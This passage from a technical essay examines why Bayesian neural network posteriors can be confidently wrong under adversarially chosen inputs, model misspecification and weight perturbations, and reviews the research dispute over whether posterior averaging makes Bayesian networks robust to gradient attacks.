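The middle column is also the average Mahalanobis distance an attacker would have to move the weights. With 100 examples, about one training set in six already puts the posterior mean on the wrong side of the boundary, so the attacker needs no perturbation. Averaging over the posterior does not help, because the symmetry of the margin keeps the predicted class the same.

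The posterior usually has low confidence when it makes these errors. With 100 examples, it puts 24 per cent of its mass on the wrong side of the boundary on average, and it puts more than 97.7 per cent there in only about one training set in 740. A 95 per cent posterior interval for the margin of this input contains the true margin in 95 per cent of training sets, even though the prior is flat. This coverage is guaranteed only if the input is fixed in advance.

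### An input chosen by someone who knows the truth

Let the weights have $d=1{,}000$ dimensions, with $n=100$, $\sigma=1$ and $\theta^*$ of length 1. The error $e=\bar z-\theta^*$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1 in each direction, but across 1,000 directions its typical length is $\sqrt{d/n}=3.16$, about three times the length of $\theta^*$. The error is also almost perpendicular to $\theta^*$, as random directions in high dimensions usually are.

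An adversary who knows both $\theta^*$ and $\bar z$ can exploit this by choosing an input halfway between the true direction and the reverse of the error:

$$x=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\theta^*-\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}\right).$$

The input's true margin is $1/\sqrt2=0.71$, but its margin at the posterior mean is $(1-3.16)/\sqrt2=-1.53$. The posterior standard deviation of the margin is 0.1, so the posterior puts the input about 15 standard deviations on the wrong side of the decision boundary. An input fixed in advance with the same true margin would be about 7 standard deviations on the correct side.

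The true weights look typical under this posterior because their Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 31.6, as expected for a draw in 1,000 dimensions. Yet only about $10^{-52}$ of the posterior mass is on networks that classify $x$ correctly, so in practice the owner would never sample one.

A prior that matches the scale of the problem makes the posterior much less confident. Under $N(0,I/d)$ a typical weight vector has length 1, as $\theta^*$ does. The posterior mean then shrinks to $\frac{n}{n+d}\bar z=\bar z/11$ and the posterior standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{n+d}=0.030$. The margin of the adversary's input is now −0.139, about 4.6 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. This prior only rescales $\bar z$, so it changes the class probabilities but not the predicted class of any input. In the Gaussian model the probability of class +1 is $1/(1+e^{-2x\cdot\theta})$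 when $\sigma=1$. At the posterior mean, the probability of the correct class is 4 per cent under the flat prior and 43 per cent under the matched one, compared with 80 per cent under the true weights.

More data shrink the adversary's room for manoeuvre, but slowly. Among inputs of length 1, the largest true margin that the posterior mean can still get wrong is $\lVert e\rVert/\sqrt{1+\lVert e\rVert^2}$:

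| Training examples | Typical length of the error | Largest true margin misclassified (maximum possible 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If an input with a true margin of 0.30 is fixed in advance, the probability of misclassifying it with 10,000 examples is below $10^{-190}$, but the adversary can still find a misclassified input with that margin.

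With $\theta^*$ of length 1 and 100 examples, the classifier gets only about 62 per cent of fresh inputs right, when 84 per cent is achievable. But accurate classifiers have the same problem. If $\theta^*$ has length 3, 100 examples give 98 per cent accuracy on fresh inputs, and the adversary can still find a misclassified input with 73 per cent of the largest possible true margin.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for this Gaussian model, with an adversary who alters a given input and leaves the weights alone. When $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$ and the noise $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single labelled example is enough to classify 99 per cent of fresh inputs correctly, with high probability. If the adversary may then change every coordinate of an input by up to $\epsilon$, the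 sample mean needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples to keep that accuracy (for $\epsilon$ between $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$). The paper also proves that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm does much better than chance. The proof draws $\theta^*$ from a Gaussian, so this limit applies even to exact Bayesian inference with the correct prior. The adversary described earlier selects an input instead of altering one, but both exploit the gap between what the data determine and the true weights.

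### Why a calibrated posterior can be this wrong

A posterior is calibrated if the statements to which it gives 90 per cent probability are true 90 per cent of the time. Gelman (2016) stresses in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* that this holds on average over the prior, when the weights are repeatedly drawn from the prior and the data from those weights. A single posterior can still be wrong, even under the matched prior. Here it gives a probability of about two in a million that the margin of the adversary's input is positive, but the true margin is 0.71.

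Bayes' theorem shows why there is no contradiction. Let $S$ be the event that someone selects a particular input. Then

$$p(\theta\mid D,S)=p(\theta\mid D)\,\frac{\Pr(S\mid\theta,D)}{\Pr(S\mid D)}.$$

If the selection depends only on the data, the ratio is 1 and the posterior doesn't change. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who argued in 1994 that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required". An adversary who looks at $\theta^*$ makes the selection depend on the weights themselves, so the ratio is no longer 1 and the original posterior must be adjusted for the selection. An owner who knew the adversary's rule could learn something about $\theta^*$ from the choice of input. The owner would also expect to be fooled, because for almost any weight vector drawn from the owner's posterior, an adversary who knew that vector could find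 an input of the same kind.

In the same example, the matched prior remains accurate when someone chooses the input using only the data. For an input along $\bar z$, where the classifier looks most certain, the flat prior gives a margin of $3.32\pm0.10$ and the matched prior gives $0.30\pm0.03$. The true margin is typically about 0.30. The flat prior therefore fails when someone uses the data to choose the input, while the matched prior fails only if they also use information that the data don't contain.

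Gelman simulated this kind of selection with a million unknown effects, drawn from a Gaussian whose standard deviation was half that of the measurement noise. He kept only the effects whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero. With classical intervals, which coincide with Bayesian ones under a flat prior, 73,774 effects passed and 13.9 per cent of them had the wrong sign. Their average estimated size was 2.45, against a true average of 0.56. With the correct prior, only two effects passed with the wrong sign, mainly because only 62 passed at all. The 62 effects had an average estimate of 0.95 and a true average of 0.97.

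The benefit is smaller in real experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 167 online experiments at Meta that had replications. Shrinking the estimates towards a common prior reduced the mean absolute error by 12 per cent, and a version that adapted the shrinkage to each experiment reduced it by 21 per cent.

Mudd and colleagues also point out that selection by the data does matter when the unknown parameter stays fixed and only the data vary. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, credits Mandel and Rinott with an early example. They estimated a success probability from a binomial experiment, but reported the experiment only if it produced at least two successes. The usual posterior is correct if each experiment has its own probability drawn from the prior, but it needs an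 adjustment if all the experiments share one probability.

An attacker can mislead a classifier by choosing which training set its owner receives. For the input with true margin 0.1, suppose a dishonest supplier collects ten training sets of 100 examples each, all from the same $\theta^*$. With 82 per cent probability, at least one of them puts the posterior mean on the wrong side, and the supplier hands over only that one. This resembles a mild form of data poisoning, but every example and label is genuine, so inspecting them individually would not reveal it. *“The” multiple comparisons problem* (2016), a reply to Gelman, draws a similar distinction between forming sensible beliefs from one's own data and reading findings that someone else has chosen to publish, which is the position the classifier's owner is in here.

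### Sampling error, a poor prior and a wrong model

A posterior can favour the wrong class for different reasons, which need different remedies. One reason is sampling error, which occurs even when the model and the prior are both correct, because a finite dataset can be unrepresentative. The posterior's uncertainty accounts for this error on average, and more data reduce it at the rate given by $\Phi(-m\sqrt n/\sigma)$.

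A poor prior makes the posterior more confident than it should be, or confident about the wrong thing. The flat prior in 1,000 dimensions amounts to believing that $\theta^*$ is very large. More data also corrects this, as long as the number of weights stays fixed. Under the matched prior, the posterior mean is the sample mean multiplied by $n/(n+d)$. This factor is 0.09 with 100 examples and 0.99 with 100,000, at which point the flat and matched priors give almost the same posterior.

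When a model is misspecified, no setting of its weights describes how the data arose, and more data can make the posterior more certain of a wrong prediction. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier assumes that the class means are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, but they are really 3 and −1, with unit noise and equally many examples of each class. The posterior mean of $\theta$ settles at 2, the best symmetrical fit to the data. An input at 0.5 belongs to class −1 with probability 0.88, because it is closer to −1 than to 3, but the model gives class +1 a probability of 0.88. The prediction for this input would change only if $\theta$ fell below zero. The posterior mean is 20 posterior standard deviations above zero after 100 examples, and 200 after 10,000.

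Adding an intercept would fix that model. More surprisingly, even when a model contains a good classifier and the prior gives it plenty of weight, the posterior can still put more weight on worse ones, however much data arrive.

### When more data do not help

*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs such a case, without neural networks or an attacker. It starts with a list of classifiers that output 0 or 1 and turns each into a probability model by assuming that it errs at some rate that doesn't depend on the input. Bayesian inference then needs a prior over the classifiers and another over their error rates.

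One classifier on the list is good and has error rate $\mu$. The infinitely many others are bad and share a higher error rate $\mu'$. Inputs are either easy or hard. The bad classifiers are all correct on easy inputs, and on hard ones each guesses independently with probability 1/2 of being right, so a fraction $2\mu'$ of inputs must be hard to give them their error rate. On an easy input, the bad classifiers' agreement therefore reveals the correct label. But the good classifier's probability model uses an error rate of $\mu$ on every input, so even the best model on the list is misspecified, meaning that it does not match the true label probabilities given the whole input.

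In a training set of $m$ examples, about $2\mu'm$ are hard. A given bad classifier guesses all of them correctly with probability $2^{-2\mu'm}$, so among the first $2^{2\mu'm}$ on the list there is probably one with a perfect record. The prior probability of the $k$-th classifier falls roughly as $1/k$, which costs the lucky one about $2\mu'm$ bits (factors of two in probability). The good classifier costs few bits under the prior but makes mistakes on the training data, which cost it $mH(\mu)$ bits, where

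$$H(\mu)=-\mu\log_2\mu-(1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu).$$

The posterior therefore prefers the lucky classifier whenever $2\mu'<H(\mu)$.

For example, let $\mu=0.2$ and $\mu'=0.3$. With 100 examples, the code length is about 60 bits for the lucky classifier and 72 for the good one, ignoring smaller terms. With 1,000 examples, the code lengths are 600 and 722 bits. The old lucky classifier makes errors on the larger training set, but there is always another lucky one further down the list, and the posterior odds in its favor grow with the sample size. At $\mu=0.2$, the error rate of the most probable classifier can come arbitrarily close to 0.36.

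Averaging over the posterior does not prevent bad predictions. To prove this, Grünwald and Langford changed the problem so that all the bad classifiers make the same mistake on a small share of the easy inputs, and averaging them reproduces it. At $\mu=0.2$, they prove that the averaged classifier's error rate can approach 0.259, which is lower than the figure they prove for the single most probable classifier. They suspect that the true figure is just as high, but have no proof.

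The result holds even if a random process picks the good classifier with exactly the probabilities that the prior assigns, so the prior over classifiers is not the cause. The data also contain enough information to find a good classifier, since a rule that chooses the one with the lowest training error plus a penalty of $\sqrt{(\ln(1/P(c))+\ln m)/2m}$, where $P(c)$ is its prior probability, converges to the best error rate. The shape of the prior still affects the size of the problem, because a prior that falls faster down the list gives lucky classifiers less probability.

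Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that nobody is likely to meet their example in practice, but they say related failures may occur in more ordinary problems. They answer the objection that Bayesian inference was never meant for wrong models by arguing that such models are hard to avoid in classification, because the modeller rarely knows how the noise depends on the input. Diaconis and Freedman had already shown in 1986 that Bayesian inference can fail with a correct model, but that failure requires a prior with extremely little mass near the truth. In Grünwald and Langford's example, the prior probability of the best model can be arbitrarily close to 1.

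One option is to enlarge the model until it contains the truth. Decision trees with a separate error rate in each leaf avoid the problem this way, but a much larger model may need far more data. Another option is to include all mixtures of the original distributions, and existing theorems suggest that the posterior would then converge. Grünwald and Langford show with three classifiers that it can converge to a mixture that predicts poorly. Each classifier alone errs on a third of inputs, but the mixture closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence errs on half. Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, explains more generally that a posterior under a wrong model tends towards the distribution that gives the data the highest likelihood, which need not be the one that makes the fewest errors.

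The theorem does not apply directly to a Bayesian neural network of fixed size. The failure it describes at unlimited sample sizes requires a set of classifiers with infinite VC dimension, meaning that they can fit arbitrary labels on arbitrarily large sets of inputs, and a fixed network of the usual kind has a finite VC dimension. But with $K$ classifiers on the list, Bayesian inference can still do worse than the penalised rule while the number of examples is below about $\log_2 K$. A million weights stored in 32 bits each allow up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, which could put this limit as high as about 32 million examples, so the limit alone offers little reassurance. However, there is no evidence that the settings of a real network behave like independent guessers.

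The closest thing to a practical demonstration is in regression. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) generated data in which about half the points were noisy values around zero and the rest lay exactly at the origin. The correct curve was a flat line, which even the simplest model contained. The model was wrong only in assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. Given 100 points and polynomials of up to degree 50, the posterior gave more weight to wiggly curves that predicted badly. When trained only on the noisy points, the model did well. The points at the origin lie exactly on the correct curve, so a check for outliers would not have flagged them. In a single model with many dimensions, the posterior eventually recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their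 evidence as experimental and do not claim to prove that the failure persists forever.

They trace the failure to what they call hypercompression, in which the average of the posterior's distributions is much closer to the truth than the individual distributions are. For a network, this would mean that the averaged prediction could have a good log score even if most of the sampled weight settings were bad. To fix this, they raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight in the posterior. Their SafeBayes method chooses the power by testing sequential predictions on the training data, and it chose about 0.4 in the polynomial example. SafeBayes predicted much better than standard Bayesian inference when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. They acknowledge in their supplementary material that it cannot solve some problems with wrong models.

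Later work has narrowed the case for this remedy. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) finds that the choice of power can matter in small samples but has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large ones. This does not refute Grünwald and van Ommen, because the 2024 analysis assumes enough data for the posterior to have concentrated, and in their experiments the posterior had not yet concentrated on the right model. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, give conditions under which the posterior mean still behaves well in large samples when the power depends on the data, but they say that how to choose the power in practice remains an open question.

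In the Gaussian model at the start of the section, lowering the power cannot correct any prediction, because under the flat prior it widens the posterior without moving the mean. A power of 0.4 reduces the adversary's 15 standard deviations to just under 10, but the input stays on the wrong side.

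## Theorems that posterior averaging protects, and the tests of them

In the Gaussian model, the adversary found misclassified inputs by moving in directions that the training data left undetermined. Networks drawn from the posterior behave differently in those directions, so their errors might cancel when averaged. In 2020 Carbone and colleagues proved a theorem about altered inputs based on this idea, which led to a dispute over whether Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust. Both concern inputs, but the reason the cancellation works for inputs also explains why it fails for weights.

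### How the gradients cancel

Most attacks on inputs follow a gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If the gradient averaged over the posterior is zero, neither attack has a direction to follow.

The argument starts from the data manifold, the surface in input space on which the data lie. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, but most settings of those pixels look nothing like a digit, so the surface has far fewer than 784 dimensions. If a network fits perfectly everywhere on the surface, its loss is constant there, so any remaining gradient is perpendicular to the surface. For any such network, Carbone and colleagues construct a partner with the same outputs on the surface and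 the opposite gradient at a chosen point on it. To do so, they add a small bump function that is zero on the surface, and a wide enough network can represent the result. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior the posterior gives them equal weight, and their gradients cancel in the average.

Matching each weight vector with one that has the opposite gradient does not show that weights with opposite gradients have the same posterior mass. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier cancellation as a conjecture and proves it with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A Bayesian neural network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights converges to a Gaussian process as its layers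 become infinitely wide.

The covariance between the outputs at two inputs is the kernel $K(x,x')$. Suppose that $K(x,x')=k(x\cdot x')$ for some smooth function $k$, that all the data lie in a linear subspace, and that $v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The covariance between the slope of the output $z$ at $x$ in the direction $v$ and the output at a training input $x'$ is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(v\cdot\nabla z(x),\,z(x')\big)=v\cdot\nabla_xK(x,x')=k'(x\cdot x')\,(v\cdot x')=0.$$

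Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the training data carry no information about this slope. Its posterior is the same as its prior, with a mean of zero and no reduction in variance. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that only the average vanishes, so individual networks can still be vulnerable.

This theorem applies to the two-weight neuron from the first section. Its training inputs lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. The slope of its score perpendicular to that line is $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$, which has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights $(1.5,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,1.5)$ give the same score at every training point but have slopes of 0.71 and −0.71.

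### What each version assumes

| Assumption | Carbone and colleagues | Bortolussi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Overparametrised limit, fully trained | Infinitely wide |
| Training data | Unlimited | Any number, for the slope off the surface |
| Prior | Uninformative | Independent Gaussians |
| Data manifold | Smooth almost everywhere | Linear subspace |
| Posterior | Exact | Exact |

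The proof in the 2022 version is complete, but it assumes a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that the cancellation holds approximately on curved surfaces, because under many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a curved surface is nearly flat over short distances.

Another difficulty with the 2020 theorem is that it concerns the gradient of the loss. A smooth, nonnegative loss is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there, with the label held fixed, is already zero for every individual network, and posterior averaging has nothing to cancel. The Gaussian-process version avoids this problem by using the gradient of the network's output.

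A zero slope at one point also does not rule out an error a short distance away. In the 2022 proof, the average slope is zero on the data surface, but an attack that starts with a random step leaves that surface. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a slope of one millionth changes the image as much as a slope of one. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged this and therefore tested the attacks.

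### Gal and Smith's idealised models

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, had already reached a similar conclusion without relying on gradients. They consider a model that fits unambiguous training data perfectly and whose output varies continuously with its input. Such a model has no adversarial examples if its architecture is invariant to every transformation that leaves the data distribution unchanged, and if its confidence drops for inputs far from the training data.

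Their example is a dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A model that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, because the rotations of that point cover the whole sphere. Without the invariance, low confidence away from the data would still prevent confident errors, but the model might also be uncertain about most valid inputs.

Gal and Smith's definition requires an adversarial example to produce a confident prediction, for instance one with a probability above 0.9. A wrong answer at 0.85 would not count, so the result protects against false confidence more than against misclassification. Bortolussi and colleagues also object that it is hard to check whether a real network has all the symmetries of its data. Gal and Smith themselves found failures in dropout networks and designed an attack that searches for "holes" where the approximate posterior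 is wrongly confident.

### Experiments offered in support

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the cancellation directly on a regression problem whose inputs lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and measured the average slope off the line. In one setting, the Bayesian networks with 16, 64 and 512 hidden neurons had slopes of 0.056, 0.061 and 0.013, compared with 0.43, 0.26 and 0.12 for ordinary networks. The Bayesian networks' slope along the line stayed near 1.2. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a problem that meets the theorem's assumption about the data.

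Carbone and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST images under PGD with $\epsilon=0.1$ (pixels range from 0 to 1), but only 85 per cent when each pixel was changed by $\epsilon$ in a random direction. Random changes did more damage than either gradient attack in three of the four combinations of dataset and inference method. The team took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished. The 85 per cent result also means that PGD had not found the worst input, so the 97 per cent does not measure robustness.

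The 2022 paper reported lower but still favourable figures. PGD failed on 86 per cent of MNIST images for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 51 per cent for variational inference and 33 per cent for an ordinary network. In a comparison of more than 1,000 networks, robustness to FGSM rose with accuracy among those sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but fell with accuracy among ordinary networks. The team also found that ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network, was less effective on the Bayesian networks.

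### What stronger attacks found

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind several of these claims. In the experiments by Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues they found three problems:

- The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses. The classifier averages probabilities, so the attack should follow the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. For the usual convex losses, averaging the gradients gives a weaker attack.
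- The code applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, this turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and makes the class probabilities look much more alike than they are.
- Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to exactly zero for many images. FGSM leaves an image unchanged when its gradient is zero.

They corrected the loss, divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, and then tested the resulting images on the original network. The accuracies on MNIST were:

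| Inference method | Attack | Reported in 2020 | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the errors, because part of the fall comes from a stronger attack. Feng and colleagues say they attacked these networks with $\epsilon=0.3$, three times the change allowed in the 2020 table. When they separately tested their own networks with smaller changes, robustness varied a lot with random seeds and training settings, and Bayesian networks had no marked advantage.

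They also trained new networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and a variational method that works on functions instead of weights. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw from its posterior. Each of the 40 PGD steps used 10 draws, and the final prediction averaged 100 draws. On MNIST with $\epsilon=0.3$, accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.1 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST with $\epsilon=0.1$, it fell to 6.7 per cent for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 8.0 per cent for the ordinary network.

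On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the larger ResNet-18 networks using the three approximate methods kept 26 to 44 per cent accuracy under FGSM, against 24 per cent for an ordinary network. Under PGD this advantage disappeared, and all four had 4 to 6 per cent accuracy.

Uncertainty might still be useful if it helped identify attacked images. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5 per cent, a random one 50, and one that rejected every clean image first 12.5. Their strongest attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to make the network more certain of it. On MNIST, it reduced the score to between 17 and 28 per cent for the approximate methods, but only to 60 per cent for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.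 That is better than chance, although Feng and colleagues describe detection as failing for every method. On Fashion-MNIST, however, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 41 per cent, which is worse than chance.

Earlier evidence for detection had problems too. In Smith and Gal's 2018 experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, pixel values went up to 255, but the code clipped noisy images to the range from 0 to 1. This made the noisy images almost identical and the network unduly certain about them. After correcting this and two other errors, Feng and colleagues found detection no better than random. Zhang and colleagues claimed in 2021 that an extra penalty in training made Bayesian networks robust, but their attack used the gradient of one randomly drawn network. Correcting that and other settings cut accuracy under PGD from 11.4 to 4.2 per cent at $\epsilon=0.16$.

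Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem in its limit, but they argue that it does not explain how real networks behave, and the evidence favours their argument. However, the network they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had only about 100,000 weights, and they leave larger networks as an open question. Their sampling runs were also so short that they may not have reached the exact posterior.

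One reason for the gap between theorem and practice is that the slopes of a stored set of samples do not cancel perfectly. If the data leave 700 input directions undetermined, each with a slope whose posterior standard deviation is 1, averaging 100 stored draws leaves a typical slope of about 0.08 in each direction. An attacker who shifts the input by 0.3 along every direction, with whichever sign does the most damage, then lowers the average score by about 17. The same change would have no effect on the exact posterior average. Imperfect cancellation could not explain the failures of variational networks that draw new weights for every prediction.

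### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, study attacks with goals beyond misclassification. In the first, the attacker picks a target for any average over the posterior predictive, such as its mean or an expected profit, and changes the input to minimise the squared gap. The gradient of this squared gap is a product of two averages, so they estimate each from a separate set of draws to avoid bias. In the second, the attacker tries to reshape the whole predictive distribution by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target distribution. The gradient of this divergence contains a ratio of averages, and estimating it from any fixed number of draws introduces bias. They remove this bias by adding corrections computed at randomly chosen sample sizes.

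In one example, a winery misreports its chemical measurements to a rating agency that uses a Bayesian neural network with three hidden neurons. A change of length 0.7 raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. Attacks on the expected price worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the network's architecture. In another example, a small variational network trained on MNIST was normally more uncertain about images of letters than about digits, and changes of length 0.5 nearly removed the difference. Making the network uncertain about digits was easier than making it confident about letters.

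The experiments used tiny networks and were not designed to compare them with ordinary ones, but they show that an attacker can control a Bayesian network's uncertainty as well as its answer. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tries to defend variational networks by training them on inputs that a simulated attacker has altered, and includes PGD+ among its tests. Feng and colleagues had objected that earlier methods of this kind replace the training data, so the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior.

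### Why the cancellation does not extend to weights

The logistic neuron has the score $w\cdot x$. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is $w$. In directions that the data do not determine, $w$ changes sign between posterior draws, so averaging over the posterior cancels the input gradient there. The gradient with respect to the weights is $x$, which is the same for every draw, so averaging leaves it unchanged. A shift of the posterior mean therefore moves the score of every sampled network by the same amount, as the earlier Gaussian calculation found.

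The shift can also destroy protection against altered inputs. Bortolussi and colleagues warn that cancellation does not hold for every distribution over weights, because it requires weights with opposite gradients to have equal mass. In the two-weight example, adding $(-1.1,\,+1.1)$ to the posterior mean leaves the scores of all training inputs unchanged but changes the average slope off the line from 0 to −1.56. Before the shift, moving the input $(1,1)$ to $(1+t,\,1-t)$ had no effect on its average score of 2. After the shift, the average score becomes $2-2.2t$, so an attacker who alters the input can reverse the prediction with $t=0.91$.

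Tampering with the training data has a similar effect. The two extra points at $(2,0)$ in the first section do not lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, so they provide information about the slope off that line and move its posterior mean away from zero. Even if the owner computes this posterior exactly, the cancellation fails because the training data no longer lie in the subspace that the theorem assumes.

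Making a network wider brings it closer to the theorem's assumptions but does not remove the weight attack either. Under the linear approximation, a class flips at a distance of $m_0/s$, a formula that does not include the number of weights. If this distance is 4, a typical weight must change by 0.04 posterior standard deviations in a network with 10,000 weights, but by only 0.004 in one with a million. The attack therefore becomes harder to see in any individual weight as the network grows.

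### What a theorem for weights would have to show

The obvious counterpart of the input theorem would be that the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights averages to zero over the posterior. This can nearly happen. Consider a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, whose output is

$$f(x)=b+\sum_j a_j\tanh(u_j\cdot x+c_j).$$

Reversing the signs of $a_j$, $u_j$ and $c_j$ together leaves the function unchanged. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the exact posterior gives both versions equal mass. If the same small shift in these weights makes one version worse, it makes the other better, so the average gradient with respect to each of these weights is zero.

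But the output bias $b$ has a gradient of 1 in every draw, so an attacker can lower every score by 4 by subtracting 4 from $b$, and averaging does not prevent this. The partial cancellation also disappears under the approximations in common use, because a Gaussian fitted around one peak of the posterior contains only one version of each unit. An attacker who can edit stored samples separately can also apply a different shift to each one.

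A useful theorem would therefore have to specify what the attacker may change (the means, the variances or individual samples) and measure the size of the change in a way that doesn't depend on how the layers are scaled. It would have to show that no allowed change alters the class given by the averaged prediction, since a zero gradient at the starting point covers only very small changes. It would also have to hold for the approximate posterior that the owner stores.

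The smoothing guarantee from the Gaussian calculation meets some of these requirements, because it covers every shift of the mean up to a stated size and does not rely on gradients cancelling. But it assumes the covariance stays fixed, and it protects the majority vote of the draws, which can differ from the class with the highest averaged probability.

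## Searching the posterior for weights that contradict a prediction

The smoothing guarantee covers small shifts of the posterior mean but does not locate the larger shifts that change the majority vote. In a network with hidden layers, an attacker has to search for them. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) describe a suitable search, though they use it to measure uncertainty. They look for adversarial models, like the weights $(-0.1,\,2.1)$ in the first section, and reason that a prediction deserves less trust if any exist for its input.

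### Why sampling can miss disagreement

The quantity they want is the epistemic uncertainty of a trained network with weights $w$, which they call the reference model. They define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and that of another network $\tilde w$, averaged over the posterior:

$$v=\int D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,w)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\tilde w)\big)\,p(\tilde w\mid D)\,d\tilde w.$$

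Another version measures how far each network's prediction lies from the posterior predictive.

The usual way to estimate $v$ is to draw networks from an approximate posterior and average their divergences from the reference. This works badly when large divergences are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of the posterior mass is on networks with a divergence of 5 nats and all the others match the reference exactly. Then $v$ is 0.05 nats, but ten independent draws have a 90 per cent chance of missing all the divergent networks and giving an estimate of zero.

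Importance sampling draws weights $\tilde w$ from a distribution $q$ other than the posterior and corrects for the difference by dividing by $q(\tilde w)$. If the product of divergence and posterior density never exceeds $c\,q(\tilde w)$, the mean squared error with $N$ draws is at most $4c^2/N$. So $q$ has to cover the weights where this product is large, and high posterior density alone does not make it large. Schweighofer and colleagues argue that ensembles miss some of these weights because gradient descent first learns the features that correlate most strongly with the labels. Networks trained from different starting points therefore tend to rely on the same features.

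Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, also use an attack to measure uncertainty, but they perturb the input instead of the weights. They move the input back and forth along the FGSM direction and record how much the output changes. This shows how close the input is to one network's decision boundary, but not whether equally good networks disagree about that input.

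### How the search works

The search looks for a weight change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ D\big(p(y\mid x,w),\,p(y\mid x,w+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p(w\mid D)-\log p(w+\delta\mid D)\le\gamma.$$

The set $\Delta$ can limit the search to certain layers or to changes below a certain size. To handle the constraint, the algorithm uses a penalty method. It starts at the reference weights and minimises

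$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde w)+c\,\big[L_{\mathrm{train}}(\tilde w)-L_{\mathrm{ref}}-\gamma\big],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the mean training loss, $L_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its value for the reference model, and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is low when the new network contradicts the reference. The algorithm raises $c$ in stages, so that fitting the training data matters more and more, and keeps the most contradictory network that stays within the limit.

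Maximising the divergence directly repeatedly led to similar solutions, many of which gave the original class an even higher probability. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore run one search per class, using the cross-entropy loss for that class as $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$. This amounts to retraining the network with the test input added under a false label. In their MNIST experiments, which use 60,000 training images, $c$ starts at 6, so the false label initially counts as much as 10,000 mislabelled copies of the input. The false label's influence halves each time $c$ doubles.

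The algorithm limits the mean training loss. This limit is much looser than it looks, because a rise of 0.001 in the mean loss over 60,000 images lowers the log-likelihood by 60 nats. The search also estimates the loss on small random batches, so, as the paper acknowledges, a network that appears to satisfy the limit may violate it on the full training set.

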